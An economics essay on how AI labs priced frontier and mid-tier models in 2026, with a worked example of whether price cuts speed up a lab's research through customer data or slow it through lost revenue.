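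Prices for top models changed much less. Woolf's figures show that OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6 Sol cost the same $5 and $30 as the model it replaced, and Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 5.

*How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a pricing model that fits this pattern. When a cheap open model arrives, customers who gain little from AI adopt the open model, while those who gain the most stay with premium models. The premium seller's best response is to cut prices for customers in the middle, who might otherwise leave or split their work between suppliers. A laggard's low price therefore reduces the leader's profit, but the leader keeps its most valuable customers.

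By September, mid-tier models offered 90% of the capability of the best ones for a sixth of the cost, according to *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026). *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) finds that the price war is increasing demand but may hurt margins.

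These price cuts don't show that the labs were trying to gain experience. A firm would also cut prices to keep customers or use spare chips, or because its own costs had fallen.

### Did the price cuts buy experience or revenue?

A lower price can increase use while reducing the money available for research. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one company hosting an open model charges 1% less, its use rises by about 1.1%. Suppose a lab faces the same response, and that serving the model costs it half of the original price. If it cuts the price by 20%:

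- use rises by 28%
- revenue rises by 2%
- revenue minus the cost of serving the model falls by 23%.

Customers may well respond less to a lab's own price cut than this estimate implies, because it compares companies that host identical models, and some of the switching happens automatically when OpenRouter sends work to cheaper hosts. Demirer and colleagues also expect total demand for AI to respond less to price than demand for a single supplier does, at least in the short run. If all labs cut prices together, their combined revenue could fall.

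Whether the price cut speeds up research depends on how much customer data matters compared with computing power. As a simple illustration, suppose that

pace of research = constant × data^w × computing power^(1 − w)

where w is the weight of customer data. Data grows with use, and the lab spends its entire research budget on computing power. The 20% price cut speeds up research only if w is above these levels:

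| Share of research budget that comes from this model's sales | Weight that customer data must have |
|---|---|
| 100% | 52% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% |

Cutting prices helps a lab that depends on sales revenue only if customer data matters more than computing power, which seems unlikely given the evidence above. It can help a lab with a rich parent company or generous investors even if data matters much less. Selling cheaply to gain experience is therefore more plausible for Google than for an independent lab with little outside funding.

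Releasing a model's weights may give the developer neither data nor revenue, because other companies can host the model, collect the payments and see how customers use it. At the end of 2025, OpenRouter listed 14 open models with at least ten hosts each. A high market share for an open model therefore overstates what its developer learns from sales, though the developer can still benefit by attracting staff or learning from people who modify the model.

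The same trade-off limits how much the leader can gain from its customers, because cutting prices to collect more data may leave it less money for chips. But if the leader can charge high prices to customers who need the best model, it gets both data and money from them. The laggard has to attract customers who care more about price, so it earns less from each one.

### When low prices stop helping

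Cutting prices is a much less effective way for a laggard to catch up if the leader keeps its best model for its own research. Because the laggard doesn't have to compete with that model, it may win more customers, and their money could help it buy chips. But its lower prices can't weaken the leader's research, because the leader doesn't rely on customers for experience.

A leader that withholds its best model gives up the sales for which it could charge the highest prices. If it depends on those sales to pay for computing power, its research may slow down. A lab with enough money from investors or from selling older models can withhold its best one for longer.

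Low prices also become less useful as AI takes over research. If a lab's AI can design experiments, run them and check the results, customer data has little weight in the formula above. A price cut that reduces profit then slows the lab's research, so a laggard does better by charging the price that earns the most profit. Labs may keep learning from customers for longer in messy practical work, where they have few good tests of their own.

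Even then, winning customers from a rival can slow it down by reducing the rival's budget. This tactic works best for a lab that can afford to lose more money than its rival, whether or not it has the better technology. A laggard with strong outside funding might use it to slow a leader that depends on sales, but a price war with a richer leader is more likely to slow the laggard.
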